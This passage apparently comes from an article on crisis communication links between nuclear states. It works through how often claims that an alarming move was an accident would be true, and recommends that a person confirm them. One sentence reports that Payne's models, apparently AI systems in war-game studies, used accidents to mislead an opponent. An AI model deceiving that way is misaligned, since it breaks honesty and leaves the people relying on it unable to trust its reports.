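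The other side would also have to believe the warnings sent over the link. Suppose one alarming move in five is an accident and a state always reports its accidents. If it also claims an accident after 10 per cent of its deliberate moves, 100 alarming moves produce 20 true claims and 8 false ones, so 71 per cent of its claims are true. If it lies about half of its deliberate moves, only a third of its claims are true, and the other side may as well prepare for an attack. Payne's models treated their accidents as chances to mislead an opponent, so both governments would probably want a person to confirm any claim that a launch was a mistake.
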